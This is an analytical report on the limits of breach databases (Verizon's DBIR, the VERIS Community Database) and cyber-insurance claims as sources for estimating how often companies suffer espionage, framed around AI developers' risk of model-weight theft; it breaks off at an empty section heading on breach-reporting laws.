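# Limits of Breach Databases and Cyber Insurance Data for Estimating How Often Companies Are Spied On

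## What is a base rate of espionage, and where might one come from?

A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined group over a defined time, before considering what is particular to any one member. Fire insurers start from base rates, and so do doctors deciding how much to trust a positive test. For corporate espionage, the base rate would be the percentage of companies of a given kind that lose secrets to an intruder in a year. Nobody can count this directly, because the victims of a good spy don't know they were spied on. The easiest substitutes are public breach statistics and insurers' loss records, both compiled for other purposes.

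Companies that build advanced AI models particularly need a base rate of espionage. Much of their value is in model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its February 2026 risk report that its weight security does not cover nation-state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next edition, Anthropic kept that limit and added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research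 organisation.

So a determined state could probably get in. A risk model also needs an estimate of how likely one is to do so in a given year. The developers' own history offers little help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers had each gone three years without a theft. Even if the true rate were 9.5% per developer per year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no thefts, and that generously assumes that every theft comes to light. A developer therefore has to use a rate from other companies.

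### Terms

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the latest edition of an annual study known as the DBIR, gives the definitions of "incident" and "breach" that most people in the field use. An incident is a security event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A breach is an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised, so possible exposure doesn't count. An attack that floods a website with traffic is usually an incident but not a breach.

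The distinction between an incident and a breach matters a good deal for spying. If an intruder spends months in a company's network and the logs that would show what left have expired, the case counts only as an incident, even if the intruder took everything. A borderline case occurred in April 2026, when, according to rud.is, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to Anthropic models for roughly two weeks. They did not reach model weights or expose customer data, so under Verizon's definitions the event was probably an incident and not a breach.

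Espionage here means an intrusion whose motive is to obtain secrets rather than money. That motive only partly coincides with who employs the attacker. Verizon notes that most espionage cases involve state-affiliated groups, but that some involve insiders who take proprietary data to a competitor. State hackers also sometimes steal money. Verizon's chronology of the year includes North Korea's theft of $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency. The same chronology includes a clear case of the kind of espionage an AI developer fears, in which a nation-state actor gained long-term access to the development environment of F5, a maker of networking products, and took source code and details of undisclosed vulnerabilities.

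To turn such cases into a rate, someone has to count the companies as well. The usual unit is the firm-year, one company observed for one year. Two hundred companies watched for five years give 1,000 firm-years, and ten intrusions among them give a rate of 1% per firm-year. The reference class is the group of companies whose history supplies the count. An AI developer could choose all companies, all software companies, or only companies that hold something a foreign government badly wants, and each choice would yield a different number.

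### A share of breaches is not a rate

Readers of the DBIR most often cite percentages of breaches. Verizon found ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, in 48% of the breaches in its 2026 edition. In an appendix on how to use the report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns that this does not mean that any organisation has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. The percentage describes only organisations that had a breach and appear in the dataset.

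An espionage share is the percentage of recorded breaches with an espionage motive, and it can move in the opposite direction from the rate of espionage. In one invented industry of 1,000 companies, 100 have a breach in a year and spies are behind 10 of them, so the share is 10% and the rate is 1% per firm-year. In another of the same size, only 10 companies have a breach and spies are behind 5, so the share is 50% but the rate is 0.5%. An executive who compared the shares would conclude that the safer industry was the more dangerous one. Verizon reports an espionage motive in 15% of manufacturing breaches, but that percentage leaves out manufacturers that had no breach, so it can't show how often spies get into a manufacturer.

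Cyentia, a research firm that studies cyber risk, estimates a base rate for incidents in general. It divides its historical data into rolling 12-month windows, counts the incidents at each firm in each window, and treats the counts as draws from a negative binomial distribution, a standard model for events that happen to some members of a group more often than others. Further modelling by industry and revenue band gives the probability that a given kind of firm will have an incident in the next year. Cyentia's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts a typical organisation's yearly chance of a significant incident at over 9%, up from about 2.5% in 2008.

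Dividing incidents by the number of companies can reverse which group appears to be at greater risk. Smaller businesses have far more incidents in total than large ones, but there are vastly more of them. Cyentia found that the rate per company is 620 times higher among the largest corporations. A developer that used the rate for companies in general could be wrong by orders of magnitude because of company size alone.

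None of Cyentia's figures isolates espionage. Multiplying the yearly chance of any breach by the share of breaches that involve espionage gives the yearly chance of an espionage breach, provided both numbers describe the same companies and the same kind of event. But the chance would come from Cyentia's "significant incidents" and the share from Verizon's confirmed breaches, two datasets with different inclusion rules. Any distortion in the share would also carry directly into the result.

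### Four kinds of source

Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) is the best-known source of breach data. For the 2026 edition, Verizon analysed more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches, in 145 countries. The cases come from Verizon's own investigations and from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms, law firms and cyber insurers. The DBIR team codes every case in a common vocabulary called VERIS, recording who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and what harm followed.

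The VERIS Community Database (VCDB) applies the same vocabulary to publicly known incidents, and anyone can download it. Notification archives are public lists of breaches that companies reported because the law required it. They exist largely because legislators wanted people to know when their personal details had been exposed.

Unlike the other sources, insurance claims come with a denominator. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines frequency as the number of claims per policy, so an insurer can calculate a true rate for its own customers. That rate counts only policyholders who noticed a loss and claimed for it, not all companies that had an intrusion. Other publishers pool claims from several insurers. NetDiligence (2025) analysed 10,402 claims and included in its financial analysis the 9,171 with a total incident cost of at least $1,000.

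These sources overlap. Verizon's contributors include the VCDB, the UK's data protection regulator, several insurers and NetDiligence. Two sources may agree on a figure because they contain some of the same events, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### How an intrusion gets into a dataset

Martin-Vegue's appendix sets out what must happen before a case reaches the DBIR. The attack has to succeed, someone has to notice it, it has to meet the report's eligibility and quality criteria, and it has to be available to a contributor. The appendix also describes the recorded population as organisations that had a breach, detected it, and reported it or had someone else report it. For espionage the list needs one more step, since a company can find an intruder and never learn what the intruder wanted. With that addition, and with the true rate counting successful intrusions only,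 the chain is:

recorded rate = true rate × detected × recognised as espionage × reported × accepted

Each of the last four terms is a fraction of the cases left after the previous step. Their product is the source's coverage, the fraction of real events of a given kind that the source contains.

Verizon acknowledges in its methodology section that many breaches go unreported and that many more are unknown even to the victim. It also says that its data is more likely to include publicly disclosed breaches and less likely to include classified ones. The shortage of classified cases matters for measuring state spying, because governments may know of intrusions that they never make public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack the access to classified threat intelligence that governments have.

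Espionage can also go uncounted because nobody recognizes it as espionage. Verizon treats "unknown" as "unmeasured" and leaves such cases out of the relevant percentage. Its 2026 report broke down 22,345 breaches by actor but 18,175 by motive. Part of the gap is presumably accidents, which have no motive to record, but a theft whose purpose nobody worked out would also be missing from the motive figures.

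Verizon accepts cases under rules that have little to do with how serious they are. A case needs at least seven coded details across 34 fields, though Verizon waives this for confirmed breaches. It also needs at least one known type of action, such as hacking or malware, and must fall within the reporting year, from 1 November to 31 October. An investigator who can establish that a design file reached a rival, but not how, may have no type of action to enter.

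This example shows how the chain changes espionage's share. The fractions below are illustrative and come from no dataset. They reflect the fact that a ransomware gang has to announce itself to collect payment, while a spy does better if the victim never finds out. The example starts with 1,000 successful breaches in a year, 200 by spies and 800 by ransomware gangs.

| Step | Espionage: fraction passing | Cases left of 200 | Ransomware: fraction passing | Cases left of 800 |
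|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 0.5 | 100 | 0.99 | 792 |
| Recognised for what it is | 0.6 | 60 | 0.95 | 752 |
| Reported | 0.4 | 24 | 0.7 | 527 |
| Accepted into the dataset | 0.5 | 12 | 0.6 | 316 |

The dataset captures 6% of espionage breaches and about 40% of ransomware breaches. It contains 328 breaches, 12 of them espionage, so a true espionage share of 20% appears as about 4%. Espionage coverage is so low because it is the product of four fractions, none of which is especially low.

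If the 1,000 breaches happened to 1,000 different companies out of a population of 10,000, the true espionage rate was 2% per firm-year and the recorded rate is 0.12%. The recorded rate is too low by a factor of nearly 17, while espionage's recorded share of breaches is too low by a factor of between five and six. The error in the share is smaller because ransomware cases are also missing, which partly offsets the missing espionage cases. The share is affected only by the ratio of espionage coverage to ransomware coverage, but every missing espionage case lowers the rate.

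That ratio can change even when the attackers' behavior doesn't. Suppose a contributor provides a complete list of victims from a known spying campaign, and the accepted fraction for espionage rises from 0.5 to 1. The dataset then holds 24 espionage cases and their share rises to about 7%, although the number of intrusions is still 200. Verizon says it expanded its bulk collection from major public espionage and extortion campaigns for the 2026 edition, so this could affect year-to-year comparisons.

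The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It leaves out false positives, such as a criminal theft that an analyst wrongly attributes to a state, which would raise the recorded rate. It also uses a single average for each step, although the cases that drop out are probably not typical. The most skilled intelligence services are presumably the hardest to detect, so a developer worried about them should expect below-average coverage.

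A large sample does not fix these problems. Verizon gives a margin of at most 0.9 percentage points for its breach figures, but that margin covers only random sampling error. Verizon describes its data as a sample of convenience, gathered from whoever could supply it, so 22,000 cases can produce a precise estimate and still miss most of the spying. *Measuring Likelihood in Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that attackers' behaviour changes faster than conventional probability baselines, so even a well-measured rate goes out of date.

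Martin-Vegue advises a company to start from the pattern in its own industry, size band and region, then adjust for evidence, the strongest being its own history. That seems right for phishing, since a company can count the times its staff handed over a password. A history with no known espionage is much weaker evidence. If the illustrative 6% coverage also held for stolen model weights, and states stole weights from all ten imagined developers in each of the three years, there would still be about a 16% chance that none of the 30 thefts reached the record.

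## Why does the espionage share in Verizon's breach report swing from year to year?

The espionage share of breaches in the DBIR rose from about 6.5% in the 2024 edition to 17% in 2025, then fell to 13% in 2026. Some of this swing may reflect real changes in espionage's share of breaches worldwide, but Verizon attributes part of the rise to a change in who sent it data. The share fell in 2026 even though the dataset held many more espionage breaches than before.

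### How Verizon assembles the dataset

Verizon gets its cases in three ways. Its own investigators record the forensic work that clients hire them to do, some partners code their cases directly in the VERIS vocabulary, and the rest keep records in their own formats, which Verizon translates. Every contributor has instructions to remove anything that could identify a victim. Software then runs nightly for roughly two months, adding missing codes and checking each record against the VERIS rules. The team also goes back to partners with questions.

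The espionage share depends more on who contributes data than on Verizon's quality filter, which probably has little effect because Verizon waives its minimum level of detail for confirmed breaches. The 2026 contributors include the cyber insurer Coalition, the ransomware negotiation firm Coveware, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency and the computer emergency team that serves the EU's institutions. An insurer mostly hears from companies that have lost money, while a counterintelligence agency presumably hears much more about spies. Contributors also come and go, as Verizon acknowledges, so the mix of data changes slightly each year.

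The motive percentages can add up to more than 100% because a breach can have more than one motive. In the 2025 edition, Verizon attributed a financial motive to 55% of breaches that began with attackers manipulating people and an espionage motive to 52%, so at least 7% had both.

Verizon warns that its dataset is short of classified cases and that a type of breach with plenty of available samples, such as ransomware, may take up too much of it. Verizon also says that because it uses the whole dataset to look for patterns, it can't use the same data to test a specific hypothesis, which would include the claim that spying rose last year.

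### Shares and counts from 2024 to 2026

In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), espionage was the motive in 17% of breaches, up 163% from the previous edition. The 2024 share must therefore have been about 6.5% (17 ÷ 2.63). The share in manufacturing rose much more steeply, from 3% to 20%.

Verizon attributes the 2025 rise partly to changes in its "contributor makeup". Espionage suddenly accounted for half of the breaches that involved manipulating people, and Verizon says this more likely reflects its own improvement at assessing data on state-sponsored groups than a colossal shift in attackers' behaviour. *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), an article in the trade magazine Security Management, reported that the DBIR team attributed the growth mainly to public cases of espionage and possibly to geopolitical tension.

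Of the possible explanations for a rise in the espionage share, only geopolitical tension would clearly mean more spying. New contributors and better assessment change only the measurement. More public cases could mean that spies were more active or that governments and security firms were more willing to name victims. More than one explanation could be true, and they don't show how much of a rise of more than ten percentage points came from real change and how much from changed sampling.

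The 2026 fall in the espionage share looks different as a number of breaches. The table multiplies each published share by the number of breaches with a recorded motive.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Nov 2023 – Oct 2024 | Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | |
| Confirmed breaches | 12,195 | 22,625 | 1.9 |
| Breaches with a recorded motive | 8,045 | 18,175 | 2.3 |
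| Espionage share | 17% | 13% | |
| Espionage breaches (calculated) | about 1,370 | about 2,360 | 1.7 |
| Breaches without an espionage motive (calculated) | about 6,680 | about 15,810 | 2.4 |

The share fell because other breaches increased faster than espionage breaches, which rose by about 70%. Even if spies had been behind 17% of all 12,195 breaches in the 2025 figures, including those with no recorded motive, there would have been 2,073 cases, still fewer than in 2026. The lower 2025 figure of 1,370 is probably close to right, since Verizon analysed the hacking methods in 1,326 espionage breaches that year.

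In 2026, the number of espionage breaches in Verizon's dataset rose by 70%, but their share fell because the whole dataset grew by 86%. Verizon says that it had expanded its contributor base and its bulk collection, which would bring in more breaches of every kind. Both the count and the share depend on what Verizon collects, so the 70% increase does not show that spying itself rose by that much.

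### What a new contributor does to the share

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 breaches, 50 of them espionage, so the share is 5%. A firm that specialises in tracking state hackers then joins and contributes 100 breaches, 90 of them espionage. The dataset now has 140 espionage cases among 1,100 breaches, so the share rises to 12.7% even though the amount of spying hasn't changed. If the firm drops out the next year, the share returns to 5%, and a reader who doesn't know about the firm would think spying had risen and then fallen.

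In general, if a dataset of *n* breaches with espionage share *s* gains *m* breaches with share *t*, the new share is

(*ns* + *mt*) / (*n* + *m*)

The formula can also be used to estimate how many specialist cases would produce the 2025 share. Suppose the true mixture had not changed since the 2024 edition, so that espionage still made up 6.5% of the breaches from ordinary contributors, and suppose it made up 90% of those from new specialists. About 1,000 specialist breaches, or one in eight of the 8,045 with a recorded motive, would then be enough to raise the overall share to 17%. Nobody outside Verizon can tell whether the specialists contributed that many, but the number isn't implausible for firms whose business is tracking state campaigns.

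Ransom payments offer something close to a natural experiment on how changing contributors affects the results, because Verizon has recalculated old years with new contributors. The 2024 edition put the median ransom paid in 2023 at $46,000. A year later, after Verizon added data from cyber insurers and ransom negotiators, the median for 2023 became $150,000. The 2025 edition gave a median of $115,000 for 2024, which Verizon revised to $150,000 in the 2026 edition after adding more contributors. These medians changed because the contributors did, not because the ransoms had changed. The median still fell from 2023 to 2024 both before and after the second revision. A trend can therefore hold even when the level changes, but checking this requires recalculating earlier years with the new data.

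Differences between regions also suggest that the espionage share depends partly on who sends Verizon data. In the 2026 edition, espionage was the motive in 3% of North American breaches, 11% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 27% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 36% in Asia and the Pacific. Applied to all the breaches in each region, these shares give at most about 250 espionage breaches in North America and about 1,030 in Asia and the Pacific, which had a third as many recorded breaches. Spies may well prefer Asian targets, and Verizon mentions regional geopolitics, but it also says that some of the gap reflects who sends it data there. It seems unlikely that spies broke into four times as many organisations in Asia and the Pacific as in the United States and Canada, and more likely that North American contributors send in many ransomware cases.

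If so, the worldwide espionage share depends on how fast each region's data grows. Adding 1,000 breaches with Asia-Pacific's espionage share to the 2026 dataset would raise the worldwide share from 13% to 14.2%, while adding 1,000 with North America's would lower it to 12.5%. Verizon has spent the last two or three years trying to correct a tilt towards North America, which improves coverage but makes comparisons with earlier editions less reliable.

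Missing data on victim size are another sign that espionage and criminal cases reach Verizon through different channels. Verizon records the victim's size for only a third of the breaches in its 2026 edition. Of these, 7,153 were at small organisations, those with up to 1,000 employees, and after rounding, 100% of those had a financial motive. Only 466 were at larger organisations. Even if all 466 were espionage, more than three quarters of the roughly 2,360 espionage breaches must be at organisations of unrecorded size. Either the contributors of espionage cases leave out the victim's size, or Verizon gathers many of those cases in bulk from sources that omit it. The 100% figure is therefore no evidence that spies leave small companies alone, though an AI developer with 800 staff could easily read it that way after looking up its size band in the DBIR.

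### How much ransomware to let in

The espionage share also depends partly on how many ransomware cases Verizon includes. Ransomware gangs post victims' names on public websites, so thousands of cases are easy to collect. In 2025, Verizon wrote that it had deliberately used only a sample of the ransomware data available to it to keep ransomware from overwhelming everything else, which was a sensible aim.

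Verizon's espionage share depends on how many ransomware breaches the report includes. In the 2025 figures, the 1,370 espionage cases made up 17% of breaches with a recorded motive. Ransomware appeared in 44% of the 10,747 breaches in Verizon's ransomware chart, or about 4,700. If all of these have a recorded motive, which is a reasonable assumption because ransomware attackers demand money, the espionage share would have been 24% with half as many ransomware breaches and about 11% with twice as many. Either choice would have been defensible.

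By the 2026 edition, Verizon had increased its bulk collection of data on both ransomware gangs' activity and espionage campaigns. Ransomware breaches roughly doubled, to about 9,400, which accounts for around half of the growth in breaches without an espionage motive. Manufacturing followed the overall pattern, with its espionage share falling from 20% to 15% while its number of breaches grew, which Verizon attributes largely to ransomware. Retail's espionage share rose from 9% to 19%, and Verizon suggests that more sophisticated attackers have noticed the sector. That may be right, but a single large campaign that hit many retailers could produce the same figure.

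Some of the ransomware cases may not be real. Verizon compared the number of victims that gangs advertised with the number of payments to their cryptocurrency wallets, and found that the median gang received payments equal to only about 9% of its advertised victims. In separate data on how cases ended, 31% of victims paid. Verizon suspects that gangs repost old breaches and invent new ones to look more successful, though it notes that victims who pay quickly may never be advertised. If a fifth of the ransomware breaches in the 2026 dataset were invented, removing them would raise the espionage share from 13% to about 14.5%, a small change compared with the effect of the sampling decision.

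### Breaches with no recorded motive

In its 2025 report, Verizon identified the type of actor behind 12,063 breaches but the motive for only 8,045 of them, or 67%. In the 2026 report, the proportion with a known motive rose to 81%. Verizon calculates the espionage share only from breaches with a known motive, so any espionage among the others could have distorted the 2025 share more than the 2026 one.

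The available data put limits on the distortion. Accidents, which have no motive to record, were about 12% of breaches in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Excluding them leaves roughly 2,560 deliberate breaches in 2025 and 2,360 in 2026 with no recorded motive. The espionage share is at its lowest if none of these were espionage and at its highest if all of them were.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
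| Published share | 17% | 13% |
| Lowest possible, if no unexplained breach was espionage | 13% | 12% |
| Highest possible, if every unexplained breach was espionage | 37% | 23% |

The ranges overlap between 13% and 23%, so a constant share of 15% or 20% in both years would fit the data. Missing motives alone could therefore explain the entire drop from 17% to 13%, even without considering changes in who contributed data. The ranges cover only breaches that reached the dataset.

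The true share is probably above the low end and below the high end. A ransom note reveals a ransomware gang's motive, but investigators have to infer a spy's motive from the tools, the target and the files the intruder opened. Spying is therefore probably more common among breaches with no known motive than among those with a known one.

### Could the report overstate espionage?

The DBIR might overrepresent spying in several ways. Most critics of breach statistics assume that the data miss spying, but both possibilities should be tested.

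The most obvious cause is public campaigns, since a published list of victims can add hundreds of espionage breaches at once. Verizon says that prompt bombing, in which an attacker sends a user login requests until the user approves one, showed up strongly in 2025 because of a couple of large state-sponsored campaigns against targets worldwide. If 500 of that year's 1,370 espionage breaches had come from one such campaign, the share without it would have been 11.5% instead of 17%. Verizon's reporting year ends on 31 October, so the spike would have appeared in a later edition if the campaign had come after that date.

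The margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches in the 2026 edition is valid only if each case is a separate draw from the population. Five hundred victims of one campaign are closer to a single event than to 500 independent ones, so the uncertainty about an espionage share is greater than the chart suggests.

Government victims also push the share up. Public bodies often have to report more kinds of incident, in more detail, than private companies do. In the 2026 edition, Verizon identified a motive for 1,201 breaches in public administration, and about 400 of them, a third, were espionage. An estimate of how often companies are spied on should exclude government victims, which lowers the overall share from 13% to about 11.6%.

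Analysts can also mistake the motive. One who sees a state group's tools may record espionage by default, yet Verizon found a financial motive in about 28% of incidents involving state-sponsored actors in 2025. Its 2026 report makes the distinction less clear by saying that state-affiliated cases tend to be driven by espionage and also help fund projects such as weapons programmes. A theft that raises money for a weapons programme isn't espionage in the sense used here. If a tenth of the recorded espionage breaches were really about money, the 2026 share would be nearer 12%. Some breaches may also be counted twice, because contributors remove victims' identities and Verizon would probably struggle to notice that a forensic firm and a government agency had both sent in the same intrusion.

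A specialist contributor or a published list of victims adds real intrusions to the dataset. This can make spying look too common relative to other breaches if the dataset captures a larger fraction of spying than of crime, but it can't push the number of recorded espionage intrusions above the number that happened. Only duplicates and wrongly assigned motives can do that, and there is no sign that they are common enough to outweigh the cases that nobody detects or reports. The espionage share might therefore be too high in a given year even though the count is still far too low.

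The DBIR overstates the espionage share only if it contains a larger fraction of the world's espionage breaches than of the world's other breaches. That is hard to believe for spying in general, because much of it probably goes undetected. It is quite plausible for a well-publicised campaign in a year when Verizon took only a sample of the available ransomware cases, as it did in 2025. This is one reason to be more suspicious of the 17% than of the 13%, though the 2026 edition also includes cases collected in bulk.

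The easiest espionage intrusions also differ from those that an AI developer fears most. In 2025, Verizon found an espionage motive in 61% of basic web application attacks, which are simple intrusions that mostly use stolen or weak passwords, and said that attackers were using weak credentials at scale against a variety of victims. Across all espionage breaches, 70% began with the exploitation of a software vulnerability, which can also reach many organisations at once. Each victim counts as one breach, whatever the intruder took, so the theft of F5's source code and a state group's login to one poorly protected mailbox would each add one to the total. A campaign that broke into one mailbox at each of 300 organisations would therefore move the espionage share far more than the loss of one company's most valuable secret.

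## Which breaches get into the VERIS Community Database?

Nobody outside Verizon can look up the breaches behind the DBIR's espionage share. The VCDB is much easier to check, because anyone can follow the links in its records to the original news stories. But it relies on public reports, so it leaves out any theft that never became public, and it contains very few cases of spying.

Verizon's DBIR research team runs the VCDB on GitHub. According to the repository's front page, *The VERIS Community Database*, the team does so because researchers and risk managers had no free, comprehensive set of raw incident records, and agreements with partners and customers limited how much of its own data the team could share. The trade magazine eWEEK reported that an early release had about 1,200 publicly known breaches.

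### From a news story to a coded record

A record begins as a GitHub "issue", an entry that anyone with an account can open to propose an incident. A volunteer or a member of Verizon's team claims the issue, reads the public reports and enters the details in an online form using the VERIS codes. The team exports the forms in batches and applies validation rules before the records appear in the database. Under the project's wiki guidelines, coders may use only public information from the linked sources.

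Some of these guidelines make espionage cases less likely to be counted. If a story has too little detail, coders tag the issue as awaiting details and leave it, so a report that unnamed hackers took designs from a manufacturer might never become a record. Coders enter "Yes" for data disclosure only if there is direct or strong circumstantial evidence, and "Potentially" if there is only reason to suspect it. But they also enter "Yes" if an attacker guesses a single password, because the attacker then knows one credential. The VCDB can therefore count a guessed password as a breach but not a suspected design theft that lacks strong evidence.

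Anyone may contribute to the VERIS Community Database, but few people do. *Resolving the cybersecurity Data Sharing Paradox to scale up cybersecurity*, a 2020 critique, found that Verizon's team and a small number of partners had supplied most of the data. In early May 2024, a single account had opened the 20 newest entries on Verizon's list of open issues.

Many issues never become records. The team picks most of those it does record at random, with a preference for the past year, and deliberately adds healthcare cases and some "priority" incidents.

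### One record, field by field

ThreatQuotient's *VERIS Community Database CDF*, a guide to importing the VCDB into security software, reproduces a complete record. The record covers WannaCry, the ransomware that spread by itself around the world in May 2017, and lists Plymouth Hospitals NHS Trust in England as the main victim.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | External, unaffiliated, country unknown |
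| Motive | Financial |
| Action | Ransomware that spread across networks |
| Data | Patients' medical data, disclosure "Yes" |
| Discovery | The attackers revealed themselves; hours |
| Confidence | High |
| Origin | Issue 9521, from the healthcare collection |
| Coded | 25 October 2017, last changed the next day |

Several of these entries are disputable. WannaCry encrypted files, but nobody has shown that it copied any, so "Potentially" or "No" would fit the guidelines better than "Yes". The record also lists more than 50 other victims, including FedEx, Honda and Russia's interior ministry, in a field that VERIS reserves for supply-chain attacks, where the intruder reaches others through the first victim. One hospital trust, Morecambe Bay, appears under two spellings, so a count of names would include it twice. A count of records would find only one victim here.

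The actor entry matters most for measuring espionage. This copy of the WannaCry record lists the attacker as unaffiliated because it was last changed two months before the US government publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017. Governments often take months or years to name the state behind an intrusion, and unless somebody reopens the record, it will contain only what was in the first news stories.

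### Size and age

The VCDB has grown more slowly in recent years. *Prioritizing Security Spending* (Sarabi, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2015) used 4,786 records. By March 2019 there were 8,198, according to *Data Frame processed from VERIS Community Database*, the documentation for a software package that includes the data. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* (Guo, Zhang and Quan, 2025) put the total at more than 10,000 and described the database as actively maintained. The VCDB therefore gained roughly 850 records a year up to 2019 and about 300 a year since then. The 2026 DBIR covered more than twice as many breaches in one year as the VCDB had gathered in over a decade.

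Guo and colleagues noted that only about 3,000 records are rated above "low" for confidence in their accuracy. The statistics on the repository's front page stop at January 2018. Most of the records describe incidents from before 2019, so anyone using the VCDB in 2026 should sort them by date first.

### Why there are so many patients and so few manufacturers

Sarabi and colleagues broke down 1,426 cases by industry. At least 194 victims were in healthcare, compared with 44 in professional, scientific and technical services and 39 in manufacturing. Only about 11% of the healthcare cases involved hacking. Most of the rest were thefts of equipment, mistakes and misuse by insiders.

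The 20 issues from spring 2024 suggest a similar tilt. Fourteen victims were American and four were Australian. At least 13 headlines mention people whose data was exposed, such as patients, employees or club members, and seven issues have a healthcare label. The sample is tiny, but it shows what one diligent reader of breach news found in a little over a week.

Part of the healthcare skew is deliberate. Verizon used the VCDB for its separate *Protected Health Information Data Breach Report* and made a special effort to collect healthcare cases. The front page gives the number of issues that came from this effort.

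| Year | All issues | Healthcare drive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,199 | 0 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3,885 | 30 | 1% |
| 2015 | 1,844 | 197 | 11% |
| 2016 | 1,996 | 516 | 26% |
| 2017 | 1,826 | 455 | 25% |

Verizon publishes these counts so that users can correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose coders turned all 516 healthcare issues and all 75 priority issues from 2016 into records, along with a random 400 of the other 1,405. Healthcare issues would then supply 52% of the records, twice their share of all issues. If eight of the random 400 were espionage and none of the other records were, the raw espionage share would be 0.8%. Each randomly chosen record stands for about 3.5 issues, so the eight cases represent 28, and the corrected share is 28 out of 1,996, or 1.4%. This correction recovers the mix of issues that people opened, but that mix still depends on what was in the news.

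Healthcare cases are also easy to find. The US health regulator publishes every reported breach that affects 500 or more people, and *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* counted 6,612 of them from October 2009 to December 2025. That is about two thirds of the number of incidents in the VCDB. The theft of a company's source code wouldn't appear on the regulator's list unless patients' records were taken too.

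Sarabi and colleagues point out that, outside healthcare, incidents mostly get into the database because outsiders noticed them or the victim had to tell customers. Their examples include a burglary at a psychologist's office in Ohio and a San Francisco traffic sign hacked to warn drivers about Godzilla. Both made the news because the public could see the result or had a stake in it, which is not the case when a spy copies a design.

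### How much espionage is in it?

Sarabi and colleagues sorted 1,960 records from 2013 and 2014 into the incident patterns that Verizon uses in the DBIR, and only 16 (0.8%) were cyber-espionage. The share was much higher in Verizon's 2013 DBIR, where state-affiliated espionage made up 20% of 621 breaches, according to Missouri State University's *One in five data breaches are the result of cyber espionage* (2013).

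These percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The 1,960 records include incidents where no data got out, such as 106 attacks that flooded websites with traffic. The espionage pattern probably also leaves out employees who steal secrets for a competitor, since Verizon has a separate pattern for insider misuse.

Neither difference comes close to explaining the gap. For the 16 cases to be 20% of breaches, only 80 of the 1,960 records could be breaches. But 333 of the records were errors, and many of those would have exposed somebody's data. If a tenth of the 272 misuse cases were really espionage, the share would still be only about 2%. Another 356 records had too little detail to fit any pattern, and even if all of them were espionage, the share would be 19%, just below the DBIR's.

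The healthcare drive can't be the main cause either, because it had barely begun by 2014 and its effect would have been too small. Only 1% of healthcare breaches in the 2024 DBIR had an espionage motive, according to Verizon's *Healthcare (NAICS 62)*. If a quarter of a dataset were healthcare breaches like these and espionage made up 20% of the rest, the overall share would still be about 15%. The shortage most likely exists because the VCDB depends on public reports, whereas some of the DBIR's contributors investigate intrusions that never reach the press.

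The DBIR's 20% isn't the true share either, since the 2013 edition was the first to include state-affiliated espionage and drew on more sources than any earlier edition.

More recent evidence is limited but suggests the same. None of the 20 headlines from spring 2024 mentions spying or stolen trade secrets. Espionage made up 17% of breaches in the 2025 DBIR, which covers the same months, and a random sample of 20 breaches from such a dataset would include no espionage only about 2% of the time. However, headlines rarely give a motive, so one or two of these cases could have been espionage.

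### What researchers have used it for

Most studies use the VCDB to work out which kinds of incident a company should prepare for, or which companies are likely to have one. Sarabi and colleagues, for example, trained a model to predict what type of incident a company would have, if it had one, from its industry, size, region and website. Because some types are underreported, they set a separate warning threshold for each, so that a rarely reported type could still trigger a warning. This is a sensible way to choose defences, but it can't measure how many incidents went unreported.

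*When to Invest in Security?* (2017), which modelled the timing of security spending, found that only 1,795 of the 5,856 records then in the VCDB involved malware or hacking. An AI developer could learn little from the rest about its exposure to foreign intelligence services.

*STRisk* (2024) tried to predict which organisations hackers would breach. To reduce the bias from missing reports, it combined the VCDB with records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US group that collects breach notices, yielding 795 hacking incidents from January 2016 to September 2019. Merging the sources helps when a public breach is recorded in only one of them. A breach that nobody disclosed is missing from both, and its victim could be placed in the comparison group of organisations assumed not to have been hacked.

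Guo and colleagues found that details such as customer reviews improved predictions of which organisations would have an incident. Reviews might reflect how well a business is run, but they might also reflect how well known it is, in which case the model would partly be predicting which breaches get reported. A low score could therefore mislead a developer that sells mainly to other businesses and has few public reviews.

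Researchers are generally open about these limits. *Exploratory Analysis of Cyberattack Patterns on E-Commerce Platforms Using Statistical Methods* (2025) used the DBIR and the VCDB, and warned that smaller firms and countries with little regulatory transparency may be underrepresented. Verizon has promoted the VCDB for risk estimates, and its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) has an appendix on the subject.

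### What an open record allows

If cyber-espionage still made up 0.8% of the VCDB, its 10,000 records would contain about 80 cases, few enough for one analyst to read in a few days. The analyst could separate stolen mailbox passwords from stolen source code, remove government victims, merge duplicates and correct the actor wherever a government later named one. The result would be a list of companies that lost secrets, and its length would be a minimum for how many did. Because the VCDB names victims, the analyst could also compare the list with intrusions known from other sources to see how many of them the VCDB had missed. Nobody outside Verizon can do any of this for the roughly 2,360 espionage breaches in the 2026 DBIR.

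## What do breach-reporting laws oblige companies to disclose?

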